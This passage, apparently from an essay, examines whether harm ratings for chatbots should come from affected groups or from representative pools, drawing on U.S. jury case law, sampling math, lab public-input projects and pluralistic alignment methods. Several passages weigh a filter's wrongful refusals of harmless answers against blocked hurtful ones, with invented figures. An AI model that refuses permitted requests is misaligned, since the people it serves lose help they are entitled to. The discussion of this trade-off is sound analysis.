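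The better raters judge attacks on their own group, the more reason a developer has to show them such attacks. In *ModelCitizens*, about 34% of the posts about LGBTQ+ people count as toxic. An LGBTQ+ rater who rated 1,000 of those posts would read about 340 attacks on her own group. If she rated 1,000 ordinary posts instead, and 2% of them attacked LGBTQ+ people, she would read 20 such attacks.

In the workshop that Pranav and colleagues describe, another group of four worried that queer annotators are routinely exposed to concentrated homophobic and transphobic hatred at work, on top of the stigma they already live with. They thought that even minor insults could add up to anxiety, depression or post-traumatic stress. These concerns can't show how common such effects are, because the group wasn't measuring annotators' health.

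Research projects usually keep the exposure short. *ModelCitizens* paid annotators at least $16 an hour for sessions of less than half an hour, warned them about the content and gave them a guide to mental health resources. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, annotators had about two weeks to judge their 100 posts, could withdraw at any time and received a $45 gift card for finishing. Of the 54 people who responded to the initial survey, 33 never finished. The researchers don't know how many left because of the material. One annotator who stayed felt uncomfortable judging posts that also mentioned or used slurs against other groups, because the annotator didn't belong to those groups.

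Conditions in a large commercial project could be much worse. Goyal and colleagues chose crowdworkers over activists partly because activists are hard to recruit, while platforms can supply many raters with a given identity. That supply makes it easier to collect impacted raters' judgments on a large scale, but also to hire a few thousand people to read hatred of their own group every day.

How much harmful material affected raters need to read depends on what outsiders can learn. If Harding and Dror are right that people outside a group can acquire much of its knowledge, a few affected raters could explain what they see, and others could apply their explanations to most of the material. But outsiders can only estimate how a remark feels to the people it targets, so some of those people will have to read the remark when that is the question.

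## Representative pools and the right to decide

Affected people may judge some harms better than other people do, but that alone doesn't mean they should decide what a model may say. Doctors know more about smoking than most voters, yet voters elect the people who set the tax on cigarettes. American courts have long faced a similar question about juries, and they have held that jurors should come from a fair cross-section of the community, a pool that leaves out none of its large, distinct groups.

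### Why courts want a cross-section

Louisiana once called women for jury service only if they had filed a written statement that they wanted to serve. In the district where Billy Taylor stood trial for kidnapping in 1972, women made up 53% of the people eligible. In his parish, they made up at most 10% of the names from which the court drew its jury pools. Of the 1,800 people the court drew over 11 months, 12 were women. Taylor's pool of 175 had no women, which would happen in about 31% of pools that size at a rate of 12 women per 1,800 people.

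In *Taylor v. Louisiana* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned Taylor's conviction and held that any defendant, including a man, can object to a jury selection system that largely excludes women. The Court gave two main reasons for requiring juries to be drawn from a cross-section of the community. A jury is supposed to check an overzealous prosecutor or a biased judge with the community's common sense, which it can't do if large parts of the community are missing. The Court also called community participation "critical to public confidence in the fairness of the criminal justice system".

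Justice Thurgood Marshall had developed the first reason in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Peters v. Kiff* (1972). Peters, a white man convicted of burglary in Georgia, said that officials had systematically kept Black people off juries. The state replied that the exclusion could not have harmed a white defendant. Marshall answered that excluding a large group removes "varieties of human experience, the range of which is unknown and perhaps unknowable". He argued that the missing experience could matter even in a case unrelated to race, and even if members of the group would not vote alike. Only two other justices joined his opinion, while three more agreed with the result but relied on a federal law against racial exclusion.

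The London records give Marshall some support, since convictions for property offenses seem to have fallen after women joined juries, which few people would have predicted. The DIVE ratings support him less, because most images would have received the same label whichever group rated them.

Marshall also argued that a defendant can almost never prove that exclusion did harm, since nobody can know which jury a lawful system would have produced or what it would have decided. A court therefore has to choose which side to favor when in doubt, and he thought it should favor the defendant. AI developers have less excuse for not knowing whether a group's absence changed the ratings, since they can ask members of that group to rate the same answers.

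A third reason is that exclusion injures the people excluded, even if it changes neither verdicts nor public opinion. Marshall recalled an 1880 decision in which the Court said this about excluding Black people from juries. Exclusion denies them an equal part in administering justice and marks them as inferior. They can sue to stop it without showing that any verdict was wrong.

### Why the rule stops at the pool

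The right to a cross-section covers only the pool, so the seated jury may look quite different. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *Taylor* that defendants "are not entitled to a jury of any particular composition". Even for the pool, the National Center for State Courts' *A Primer on Fair Cross Section Jurisprudence* (2010) describes the law as a minimum standard that falls short of perfect representation. In *Duren v. Missouri* (1979), however, the Court ruled that pools with about 15% women were not reasonably representative. The selection system itself had caused the shortfall, at both the list and the summons stages.

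Only the pool has to be representative, partly because a jury of 12 can't match the shares of every age group, religion and ethnicity in a county, and a jury of six can match even fewer. The U.S. Supreme Court gave the legal reason in *Holland v. Illinois* (1990). The jury pool had 30 members, two of them Black, and the prosecutor struck both. Holland, who was white, argued that this violated his right to a jury drawn from a cross-section of the community. The Court disagreed by five votes to four. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the Constitution guarantees an impartial jury, not a representative one. A representative pool stops the state from filling the list with people who favor its side. Each side may then strike the people it fears most, which should remove the extremes at both ends. Racially motivated strikes are still illegal, but under the separate guarantee of equal treatment.

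Scalia's argument works only if both sides have a balanced power to strike jurors. When a developer removes raters for disagreeing with its staff, no opposing side can remove raters too, so a representative list of recruits gives much less protection than it does in court.

What counts as a distinct group also matters. In *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld death qualification, even assuming that it makes juries somewhat more likely to convict. The Court named Black people, women and Mexican Americans as examples of distinctive groups, but held that people who share only an attitude that would keep them from doing part of a juror's job are not such a group. It also held that a jury is impartial if its members will conscientiously apply the law and find the facts, and that it doesn't need a balance of leanings.

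That view suits raters who apply a detailed policy better than raters who are asked what they themselves find harmful, because in the second case the developer wants to learn the raters' leanings. The Court made a similar distinction in *Lockhart*. It was more worried about unbalanced juries in capital sentencing, where jurors have wide discretion, than in decisions about guilt. A rater with vague guidelines or none is more like a sentencing juror.

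Whether a balanced pool is enough also depends on how the raters' judgments are combined, since majority voting can override a small group that a unanimity rule would protect.

### Which population to mirror

Courts know which community a jury should come from, because the Constitution refers to the state and district where the crime took place. No comparable rule determines which population a chatbot's raters should represent. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three kinds of reference: a whole population, countries or regions compared with one another, and social groups within a population. They point out that a national average and the average for one age group are different targets, even if both come from the same survey.

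The choice of pool can decide a label. Among the invented raters from earlier, 60% of nondisabled people and 5% of disabled people prefer the interview answer with the remark about inspiration. Suppose that disabled people make up 15% of a country's residents but only 8% of the chatbot's users, perhaps because it works badly with screen readers. A pool that mirrors the country would prefer that answer 52% of the time, and one that mirrors the users 56% of the time. A pool of disabled job seekers, the people who receive the remark, would prefer it 5% of the time.

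Each population has a drawback. A country is easy to define and has a census, but a model released worldwide also affects people in other countries. Users have the most contact with the model, but those it treats badly may leave, and a pool that mirrors the remaining users will then contain fewer people who object. A chatbot can also harm people who have never used it, for example by slandering them or by mocking their ethnic group in text that a user posts elsewhere.

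One answer to who should decide is the all-affected principle from democratic theory, under which everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that the most natural version of this principle is circular. Suppose a country votes on whether to dam a river that flows into its neighbor. The neighbor's farmers will lose water only if the country builds the dam. Whether they are affected therefore depends on the result, which may depend on whether they can vote.

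Goodin's solution is to include everyone who could be affected by any possible outcome of the vote. But voters can choose what to vote on, and a country could in principle vote on almost anything, so he concludes that this rule would give nearly everyone in the world a say on nearly everything.

Harm labels have the same problem. To recruit the people an answer harms, a developer must already have some idea that it harms them, but the raters are supposed to find that out. Blocking an answer also affects people. If a model refuses to explain how a poison works, it protects possible victims but leaves a worried parent without the facts, so the two may want opposite labels.

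The principle also supports different rater pools depending on what counts as the decision. It supports a small pool made up mostly of wheelchair users for judging one remark to wheelchair users, but something close to a sample of the world for setting the general standard that a model will apply to a billion people. Supporters of impacted raters and supporters of representative pools can therefore both appeal to the principle, and they disagree partly about whether to decide harm one topic at a time or all at once.

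### Hearing from small groups without giving them extra votes

A pool can mirror a population accurately and still reveal almost nothing about its smaller groups. If n randomly chosen members of a group answer a yes-or-no question and a share p say yes, the 95% margin of error is about:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

In a representative pool of 1,000 raters, a group that makes up 2% of the population has about 20 members. If half of them call an answer harmful, the margin of error is 22 percentage points, so the true figure for the group could be from 28% to 72%.

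The developer can recruit more members of the group than its share of the population, which is called oversampling, and correct for this when it calculates the overall result. Each group's result counts in proportion to the group's share of the population, w:

overall share = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂

| Pool of 1,000 | Margin for the small group | Margin for the whole population |
|---|---|---|
| 20 members of the group, 980 others | 22 points | 3.1 points |
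| 200 members of the group, 800 others | 7 points | 3.4 points |

Oversampling makes the estimate for the group about three times as precise and the overall estimate only slightly less precise. It doesn't give the group more influence over the overall result, because each member's rating in the second pool counts about a twelfth as much as anyone else's. If 90% of the group and 30% of other people call an answer harmful, the overall figure is 31% with this weighting and 42% without it.

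Oversampling a small group helps a developer learn what its members think, while extra weight lets their opinion count for more than the group's size would justify. Someone who objects to extra weight therefore has no reason to object to oversampling.

Wu and Bodhwani warn that finer divisions leave fewer people in each group. Dividing 1,000 people by five age groups, two genders and six religions creates 60 groups of about 17 people, each with a margin of error of about 24 percentage points. The formula requires groups that don't overlap, so adding up separate results for disabled people, Muslims and women would count a disabled Muslim woman three times. Weighting also can't supply the opinions of people who didn't take part. If a developer expected 20 members of a group and only five join, it can count each of them four times, but one careless or unusual person then accounts for a fifth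 of the group's result.

### Objections to extra weight

The simplest objection to giving impacted raters more than their share of influence is that people have equal standing. In an election, a farmer's vote on farm policy counts the same as anyone else's. A rater whose judgment counts a third as much as her neighbor's could fairly ask who decided that her view of decency matters less.

A second objection concerns impartiality, and the cases contain two ideas of it. Under *Lockhart*, each juror must be willing to apply the law fairly, so having suffered a harm doesn't by itself disqualify anyone. *Taylor* quotes an earlier opinion in which a broad mix of people provides "diffused impartiality" because no single outlook dominates. An impacted rater can meet the first standard, but a pool in which one group has the deciding vote fails the second, however fair its members are. An ordinary pool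 in which nondisabled people outvote disabled people on every question about disability also fails the second.

Somebody also has to choose the groups. The Supreme Court's short list of examples did not include people who oppose the death penalty. A developer would have to decide whether to include religious minorities, fat people, former prisoners or people with unpopular political opinions, all of whom can be targets of abuse. The developer also has a commercial interest in the choice. It could pick groups that dislike refusals if it wants fewer of them, or groups that object to a great deal if it fears bad publicity.

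Giving a group extra weight can also treat its members as interchangeable. Carbone and Plaut (2014), in *Diversity and the Civil Jury*, contrast two views. On the identity-blind view, which they find in the law on racially motivated strikes, race has no bearing on whether a person can serve. On the identity-conscious view, group differences can affect how people see a case. In *Taylor*, the Court took a middle position. Quoting an earlier decision, it accepted that neither women nor men act as a class, but held that a community of only one sex differs from a community of both.

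That position is enough to justify including a group, but it is a weaker argument for giving the group extra weight. If a developer counts each disabled rater three times, this also triples the influence of those who like the remark about inspiration, and of any individual's quirks. Annotators who judged reclaimed slurs agreed so little that tripling the weight of a few people would have produced labels that depended mostly on which few took part.

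Finally, a filter's mistakes affect people other than the raters. Suppose 1,000 users ask a chatbot how to talk to a disabled colleague, and 30 of the draft answers contain something hurtful. A filter trained on ratings from an ordinary pool blocks 25 of those and 200 harmless answers. A filter trained with extra weight for disabled raters blocks 29 hurtful answers and 300 harmless ones. The second filter blocks four more hurtful answers, but 100 more people lose a useful reply, so the change is worthwhile only if a hurtful answer is at least 25 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal. These numbers are invented, and in practice the extra weight could also reduce refusals, since in-group raters often clear content that outsiders flag. But an objector is right that the developer has to count both kinds of error, and some of the people who lose a useful reply will be disabled.

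### Unequal stakes and past exclusion

The main reply to the argument from equal standing is that equal votes are fair only when people have roughly equal stakes. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that a person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. If the model drops the remark, a nondisabled rater who likes it loses a pleasant phrase, but if the model keeps it, a disabled job seeker may lose confidence before an interview. On this view, counting them equally gives the nondisabled rater too much power.

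Stakes are hard to measure because nobody can observe them directly, and people who know that a high stake brings more votes have a reason to exaggerate. Group membership is a rough substitute, but using it brings back the problem of choosing groups. The argument is therefore most convincing where the difference in stakes is obvious without asking anyone, as with the remark, and weakest where a refusal would also seriously harm somebody, as with the worried parent.

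Past exclusion is another argument for giving a group extra influence. If officials or companies have long left a group out, the written rules that raters apply will reflect the people who were included, and a newly representative pool will still be applying those rules. This supports temporarily giving the group a larger role in revising the rules more clearly than it supports permanently giving its members' ratings more weight.

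Jane Mansbridge, a political scientist, worked out when such measures make sense in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women? A Contingent "Yes"* (1999). Her subject is descriptive representation, in which the people who represent a group share its characteristics or experiences. She argues that it has real costs, above all the suggestion that all members of a group are essentially alike, and that it is worth those costs under particular conditions. Two of them concern communication:

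- **Mistrust.** Members of a group that others have mistreated may speak openly only to one of their own.
- **Uncrystallized interests.** When an issue is new, nobody has yet worked out what the group wants, and a representative who shares the group's experience is more likely to react as its members would.

The other two concern status. If a group has been excluded by law in the past, seeing its members in office counters the idea that they are unfit to rule and can also make the institution seem more legitimate to the group.

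Harm from chatbots meets the second condition well. No disability organization had a settled position on how an AI should congratulate people until AI systems started doing so. But Mansbridge argues that a group may need more than its proportional share of seats when a legislature deliberates, so that its members can show their range of opinions and support one another, while each group's power should match its numbers when members vote on conflicting interests. Her argument therefore supports adding impacted people to the discussions that produce a policy, but gives much less support to counting their ratings several times.

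### Whose decisions people accept

Researchers can test the courts' second reason for a cross-section, which is public confidence. Diamond and Hans (2023), in *Fair Juries*, conclude that people are more likely to see representative juries as legitimate and that racial representation seems especially important. Carbone and Plaut cite a survey, taken after the 1995 murder trial of O. J. Simpson, in which 67% of respondents agreed that racially diverse juries reach fairer decisions than single-race juries. But people who agree with that general statement may not apply it to an actual verdict.

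In an experiment reported in *Race, Diversity, and Jury Composition*, Ellis and Diamond (2003) gave adults eligible for jury service a description of a criminal case. As Carbone and Plaut describe the design, the researchers varied whether the jury was racially uniform or mixed and whether it convicted or acquitted. People rated the trial as fairer with a mixed jury when the verdict was guilty, but the jury's composition made no difference to their ratings when it acquitted.

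Composition thus seems to matter most when a decision hurts someone. Amanda Clayton, Diana O'Brien and Jennifer Piscopo found a similar pattern in *All Male Panels?* (2019), which used a nationally representative sample of Americans. Participants read about a legislative committee deciding on penalties for sexual harassment. The committee had either eight men or four men and four women, and it either strengthened or weakened the penalties. Whatever the committee decided, people thought the process more legitimate when half of the members were women. This also held for a policy with no special connection to women. The committee's makeup affected whether people thought the decision itself was right mainly when the decision went against women's interests. This effect may have been stronger among men, who tended to hold less firm views on the subject.

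Juries did less well in a study of content moderation. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), Christina Pan and colleagues showed American Facebook users a series of moderation decisions and randomly attributed each one to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants considered the expert panels more legitimate than the juries or the algorithms, although the researchers had reason to expect juries to do best because they are independent of the company and represent its users. Whether participants agreed with a decision also mattered more than who had made it.

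These results don't necessarily conflict. The first two experiments changed who sat on a body whose authority people already took for granted, and the third changed the type of body. Americans are familiar with courtroom juries, but a jury of Facebook users is new to them and may sound like a group of untrained strangers. Carbone and Plaut also suggest that a mixed jury should add legitimacy only for people who believe that group differences matter to the case. Someone who thinks any sensible person would rate the remark about inspiration the same way has no reason to trust a mixed pool more.

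Diamond and Hans report that an in-depth study of criminal cases in state courts found that a jury's diversity did not predict hung juries. The predictors were close evidence, conflict among the jurors and doubts about the fairness of the law. The finding matters because some people expect varied juries to be unable to agree, and a body that could never agree would presumably lose public confidence too.

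### Acceptance and entitlement

The experiment on all-male panels also shows why public acceptance is a poor test of whether a group has had a fair say. Adding four women made people more willing to accept a decision that weakened protection for women. The public would have been just as reassured if those women had argued for stronger penalties and lost, or if the chair had chosen them because they would agree. A company could gain the same acceptance by announcing a diverse pool of raters and then discarding the ratings it found inconvenient.

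Whether people accept a decision-maker is a separate question from whether it is entitled to decide. A court that protects an unpopular minority may have every right to decide even if most of the public rejects its decision. Pan and colleagues' participants preferred experts, but that doesn't give experts a right to set the rules of public debate.

People have a claim to share in a jury's power because it is the power of the state, which they can't escape by going elsewhere. Developers are private companies, and people don't normally think that a private company such as a publisher owes its readers a vote on its style guide, since they can buy other books. The comparison with juries becomes stronger as a model becomes harder to avoid, for example when employers, schools or government offices use it to deal with people who never chose it. It is also stronger for bystanders than for customers,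 because someone whom a chatbot insults in another person's conversation can't prevent this by cancelling a subscription.

Even if people have a claim to take part, rating may not satisfy it. Jurors' votes decide cases, and serving can also affect what jurors do afterward. In a national study that Carbone and Plaut summarize, people who had rarely voted were more likely to vote in later elections after serving on a criminal jury. Serving on a civil jury had no such effect, and the researchers suspect that jurors found those trials less engaging and less important. A rater who compares answers alone, for pay, and never learns how the ratings were used has even less reason to feel part of a decision.

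### What laboratories have done with public input

Several developers have asked the public directly what their models should do. The best-known attempt is *Collective Constitutional AI*, which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran in 2023. Anthropic trains its models partly on a constitution, a written set of principles that an AI grader uses to compare answers. The project asked about 1,000 Americans, chosen to be broadly representative of the country's adults, to propose principles and vote on one another's proposals. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 34 each.

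The voting platform, Polis, sorts participants into opinion groups by how they vote. The project favored statements that did well in every group, using a score that multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. If 70% of each of two groups support a statement, it scores 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If 95% of the first group and 30% of the second support it, it scores 0.29, although its average support is only slightly lower, at 62.5%. This rule protects each opinion group from being overruled by the other. It doesn't protect disabled people in the same way, since they may be scattered across both groups, and it tends to drop statements that divide the groups, including proposals to favor a particular minority.

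About half the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The researchers trained one small model on each constitution. The two models were about equally capable, and people who talked with them found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a test that covers nine kinds of social difference, including disability.

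The exercise had a small lasting effect on Anthropic's products. For its Claude 3 models, released in March 2024, the company added a principle from the exercise that encourages respect for disability rights. Representative samples can therefore support a minority's interests without giving it extra weight, at least when few people oppose the principle. But it is much easier to agree that an AI should respect disabled people than to agree on whether "inspiration" is disrespectful, and the exercise did not include questions of the second kind.

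Anthropic kept control throughout. Its researchers and their partners wrote the statements that started the discussion, removed some submissions, and turned the rest into principles a model could use. The company then decided what to adopt. In January 2026, without a public vote, it replaced the list of principles with a long document that its staff wrote with comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models.

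Other companies have run different kinds of exercises but also kept the final decision for themselves. In 2023, OpenAI gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to design democratic ways of setting rules for AI. The same year, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to consider how chatbots should behave. Participants read briefing materials, discussed the issues with each other, and answered the same questions before and after. Ordinary raters don't have such discussions, but the results were still only advisory.

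In August 2025, OpenAI published results from a project that was closer to ordinary rating work. More than 1,000 people from different countries ranked possible answers to prompts where people's values differ, and explained their choices. OpenAI compared the rankings with the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave. The rankings mostly matched the spec. Where they didn't, OpenAI changed some passages, postponed other changes and rejected the rest. It also published the proposals it rejected, so outsiders can see where its policy differs from public opinion, which few developers allow. But OpenAI chose the prompts and candidate answers, and decided which changes to make.

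The size of these samples limits how well they can measure the views of affected groups. A sample of 1,000 people would include about ten members of a group that makes up 1% of the population, and the margin of error for their opinion would be about 31 percentage points. None of these exercises was designed to find out whether such a group disagrees with everyone else. A principle can win broad support even if the people it concerns most would have worded it differently.

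In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of participation by how much power they give citizens. She placed consultation below the middle because the people consulted have no assurance that anyone will act on what they say. By that standard, the laboratories have consulted the public without sharing the decision. Unlike a judge, who must accept a jury's acquittal, a company can keep its policy even if the public disagrees with it.

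## Designs that combine affected and representative raters

A developer can use different pools of raters for different questions. Several research teams have built systems that give affected people more influence over some content and leave the rest to a broader group. These systems change either who rates the content or how much each group's ratings count.

### Predicting each rater's vote

A developer with ratings from thousands of people can train a model to predict how each of them would rate something new, and then choose whose predicted votes count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, did this with the same 107,620 online comments that Mishra and colleagues later reanalyzed. Five people had rated each comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). There were 17,280 raters in all, and most of them had rated only 20 comments. The method has four steps:

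1. **Predict.** The model combines a comment's text with a rater's past ratings and group memberships, much as a streaming service predicts what a viewer will think of a new film.
2. **Compose.** The developer describes who should fill each of 12 seats, such as a Black woman or a conservative.
3. **Sample.** The software randomly picks raters who fit the seats, predicts their scores and averages them. It does this for 100 juries.
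4. **Decide.** The median of the 100 averages is the verdict. An average of 1 or more counts as toxic.

Suppose the model predicts that disabled raters would give the "inspiration" remark a 2 on average and that nondisabled raters would give it 0.6. A jury with two disabled members averages 0.83 and passes the remark, while a jury with four averages 1.07 and flags it. The software can also search for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a verdict, which here is two more seats for disabled raters.

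Jury seats can also depend on the topic. In one of Gordon and colleagues' examples, six seats stay the same for every comment, and the other six go to women if the comment is about #MeToo or to Black raters if it is about Black Lives Matter. If the six permanent seats mirrored the population, half of each jury would be representative and the other half would be raters from the affected group.

### How accurate the juries are and what they change

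On comments it had not seen, the model's predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 points on average. An ordinary classifier, which makes the same prediction for every rater, was off by 0.90. A version that knew raters' groups but not their individual histories was off by 0.81, so group membership accounted for less than a third of the improvement. The ordinary classifier did worst for Black raters, with an average error of 1.12, which jury learning reduced to 0.65.

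Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to each compose a jury. The 16 usable juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members in the original pool. When these juries replaced the ordinary classifier, an average of 13.6% of decisions changed. The changes tended to affect comments that raters disagreed about: two random raters disagreed about 46.4% of the comments whose label changed and 37.2% of the others.

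The 13.6% probably overstates the effect of jury composition, because the comparison also changed the model, and the two models would differ even with the same raters. When Gordon and colleagues had both models predict the average rating of ten actual raters, jury learning was off by 0.27 points and the ordinary classifier by 0.41. To isolate the effect of composition, they would have to run a jury that mirrors the original pool through the jury-learning model, then count how many decisions change when only the jury's composition changes.

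### Jurors who never meet or agree to serve

Predicted jurors don't deliberate. Gordon and colleagues say they borrow only two features of real juries, a group vote and a way of choosing members. Their system therefore can't produce the fuller discussion that researchers have found in mixed juries.

The raters scored comments for an earlier study and did not agree to serve as jurors, yet a model can now cast votes on their behalf about any number of comments they will never see. Unlike real jurors, they cannot ask to be excused or change their minds. Gordon and colleagues raise a related privacy problem, since a diverse jury may require records of traits such as sexual orientation that an attacker could recover. They also warn that a platform could blame its juries for unpopular decisions, and want companies to publish each jury's composition so that outsiders can challenge it.

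The predictions may also be poor for people the model has little data on. Xu and colleagues tested a version of jury learning on five datasets. It was often among the second-best methods, but it did much worse on the toxicity comments, which Gordon and colleagues had designed it for. Only 40% of the raters of those comments appeared in both the training and the test data, compared with 85% to 92% in the other datasets. That could explain the poor result, because most of jury learning's advantage comes from data on individual raters.

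For groups with few raters, Xu and colleagues tried adding ratings generated by a language model. These matched people's ratings moderately well, but the best way to mix the two varied by dataset.

### Juries that choose a chatbot's answer

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, describes a related system for chatbots. The chatbot drafts several answers, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Each juror n scores an answer with the formula

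rₙ = wₙ₁v₁ + wₙ₂v₂ + … + wₙₖvₖ

The v's are scores on k dimensions that the system learns once from many people, and the w's measure how much juror n cares about each dimension. To add a juror, the system only has to estimate a new set of w's. Freedman cites research in which ten comparisons per person were enough to do this.

The main voting rule is instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the answer with the fewest first choices and passes each of its votes to that juror's next choice. Adding a near-copy of an existing answer doesn't change the result. This is useful because chatbots often draft several similar answers, which could otherwise split the votes of jurors who like them.

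So far Freedman has tested the system only on simulated raters with values meant to resemble those of the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. The fixed dimensions could also be a problem for small groups. If no dimension covers condescension toward disabled people, a new disabled juror can't express an objection to it, whatever her weights.

### Training for the worst-off group

Standard training raises the average reward, so it can sacrifice a small group to please a large one. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, instead train the model to raise the lowest average reward of any group:

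maximize over models π: the minimum over groups u of [average reward of π for group u] − β × (distance of π from the original model)

The second term keeps the model from changing too much. The method doesn't require information about raters' backgrounds. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices, refits each reward model to its raters, and repeats the assignment and refitting until the groups stop changing. Then, at every training step, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the main model in that group's favor.

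The next table applies the rule to the interview answer, with invented rewards whose gaps match the earlier example.

| | With the remark (x) | Without it (y) |
|---|---|---|
| Nondisabled raters | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Disabled raters | −1.0 | 1.9 |
| Average if 10% are disabled | 2.06 | 1.99 |
| Lowest group | −1.0 | 1.9 |

The average favors keeping the remark, while the lowest-group rule favors dropping it. The lowest-group rule ignores group size, so it would give the same result if disabled people were 1% of raters. That protects a small group with a serious complaint. But it would equally protect a small cluster of careless or eccentric raters whom nothing satisfies, and everyone else would get a model trained to please those raters.

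The rule is also hard to apply because comparisons reveal only the differences between rewards. The disabled raters' rewards could just as well be 2.5 and 5.4. The lowest-group rewards would then be 2.4 with the remark and 2.0 without it, and the rule would keep the remark. A developer therefore needs evidence beyond comparisons to put the groups on a common scale before it can say which group is worst off.

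The experiments offer limited support. In a small test, 80% of simulated raters wanted positive movie reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Standard training produced positive but wordy reviews, while the new method produced positive, short ones. In a larger test, GPT-4 simulated the raters and judged the results. For one group, the new method's answers beat the original model's 60% of the time. Standard training scored 45% when the other group outnumbered this one ten to one in the data, and 52% when the groups were equal. The new method seems to have learned from equal numbers of both groups, so the closer comparison is with 52%, and with only 50 test prompts, a gap of eight points could easily be chance.

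*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the movie-review experiment with smaller minorities. The fewer raters the minority had, the worse the model performed for it, and the minority had to supply about 20% of the data to come close to parity. This is because each group's reward model learns only from that group's comparisons. The bound on the model's error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so a group with a hundredth as many has a bound about ten times as large. SharedRep-RLHF instead learns common features from everyone's data and uses each group's own data only to learn how to combine them. This raised win rates by up to 20%, but it could miss a concern that only the small group has.

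A developer could also choose a less extreme rule. *Projection Optimization* (2025) places the lowest-reward rule at one end of a family of ways to combine rewards. Milder rules in such a family can favor those who are worse off without ignoring everyone else.

### Matching raters to the content

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) asked affected people directly, instead of predicting what they would say as all of these methods do. At Google DeepMind, 225 people tried to provoke a chatbot into breaking content rules, producing 8,360 conversations. If an attack targeted a group defined by race, gender or both, two members of that group judged whether the chatbot had broken the rule, on a four-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely". Medical professionals judged medical conversations, and fact-checkers judged those about public affairs.

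The two raters also wrote down their reasons. If their ratings were at least two points apart, a third person from the same group read the conversation and both explanations, then added a rating and an explanation. The researchers kept all three ratings. The third raters usually weighed both arguments instead of just picking a side, and they often identified what the dispute was about, such as whether a fictional story can promote hatred.

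The two-point trigger misses some disputes. If one rater thinks the chatbot probably broke the rule and the other thinks it probably didn't, their ratings are only one point apart, so nobody arbitrates.

To test the effect of matching, Weidinger and colleagues also collected ratings from people outside the targeted group. In-group raters found a violation in 45% of conversations. The paper's text gives 30% for out-group raters, but its breakdown by rule gives 41% for both hate speech and stereotypes, so the true gap is probably nearer five points than 15. The difference was statistically significant for hate speech (50% against 41%) but not for stereotypes. Most conversations had only in-group or only out-group raters, so differences between the conversations may also have contributed to the gap.

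When explaining their ratings, in-group raters more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes, which the "inspiration" remark resembles. Out-group raters more often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge something the user said. A pool with only one kind of rater would probably miss some of these problems.

Matching has practical limits. The team couldn't recruit as many nonbinary people, Asian men or Hispanic men as it wanted. The arbitrator also comes from the targeted group, so nobody represents the other users whom a stricter rule would affect.

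### Choosing which answers need a panel

Panels take up more people's time, so a developer may want to use them only where people are likely to disagree. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for the volunteer moderators of Reddit communities, who usually decide cases alone. In one earlier audit, pairs of moderators disagreed on 23% of comments. The tool uses past decisions to predict how each moderator would vote on a new case, and recommends a panel if it predicts a split. Unlike in jury learning, people still make the decision. In the planned design, moderators couldn't see their colleagues' votes before casting their own.

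In a simulation with the toxicity comments, sending a third of cases to a panel made decisions roughly as consistent as sending all of them. For a real rule from the community r/ChangeMyView, applied by crowdworkers, 60% of cases had to go to a panel to achieve this. With three-member panels, these shares require an average of 1.7 and 2.2 votes per case, compared with three if every case goes to a panel.

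The tool chooses which cases go to a panel but not who serves on it, since any moderator may join. It predicts disagreement only among the people it has learned from. If none of the moderators is disabled and all of them like the "inspiration" remark, the tool will predict agreement and won't recommend a panel. To avoid this, a developer would have to include affected people among those whose votes the tool predicts.

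### Setting group weights after training

*A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026), published in November, presents a model that separates how each group judges a text from how much weight those judgments get. The model predicts how raters from group a would judge a text about group t. It has one component for each rater group and one for each target group, so four of each require eight components, compared with 16 if every pairing had its own.

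After training, the developer chooses weights π(a, t), which add up to 1 for each target group:

chance of "harmful" = sum over rater groups a of π(a, t) × (predicted chance that group a says "harmful")

Suppose that 60% of disabled raters and 20% of nondisabled raters would call the "inspiration" remark harmful, and that the model flags a remark when the weighted average exceeds 50%. If disabled raters get a weight of 15%, roughly their share of the population, the average is 26% and the remark passes. If they get all the weight, the average is 60% and the model flags it. The label changes when their weight exceeds 75%. The developer can try different weights without retraining the model, and anyone who knows the weights can see whose opinion decided the label.

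Gupta and colleagues tested the model on two collections of online posts, using four racial groups. When the group each post targeted was known, the model scored 0.65 on a combined measure of missed harms and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Two earlier methods scored 0.55 and 0.49. When software predicted the targeted group instead, the model's score fell to 0.59. Even with known targets, the model detected only 53% of harmful posts targeting the Asian group, compared with 70% for the Black group.

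These tests gave all the weight to the group that a post was about, so they measure how well the model predicts that group's labels and can't show which weights are best. The model also uses only raters' groups, not their individual histories. This protects privacy but omits the information that helped jury learning most.

### Letting affected people describe harms and a representative body weigh them

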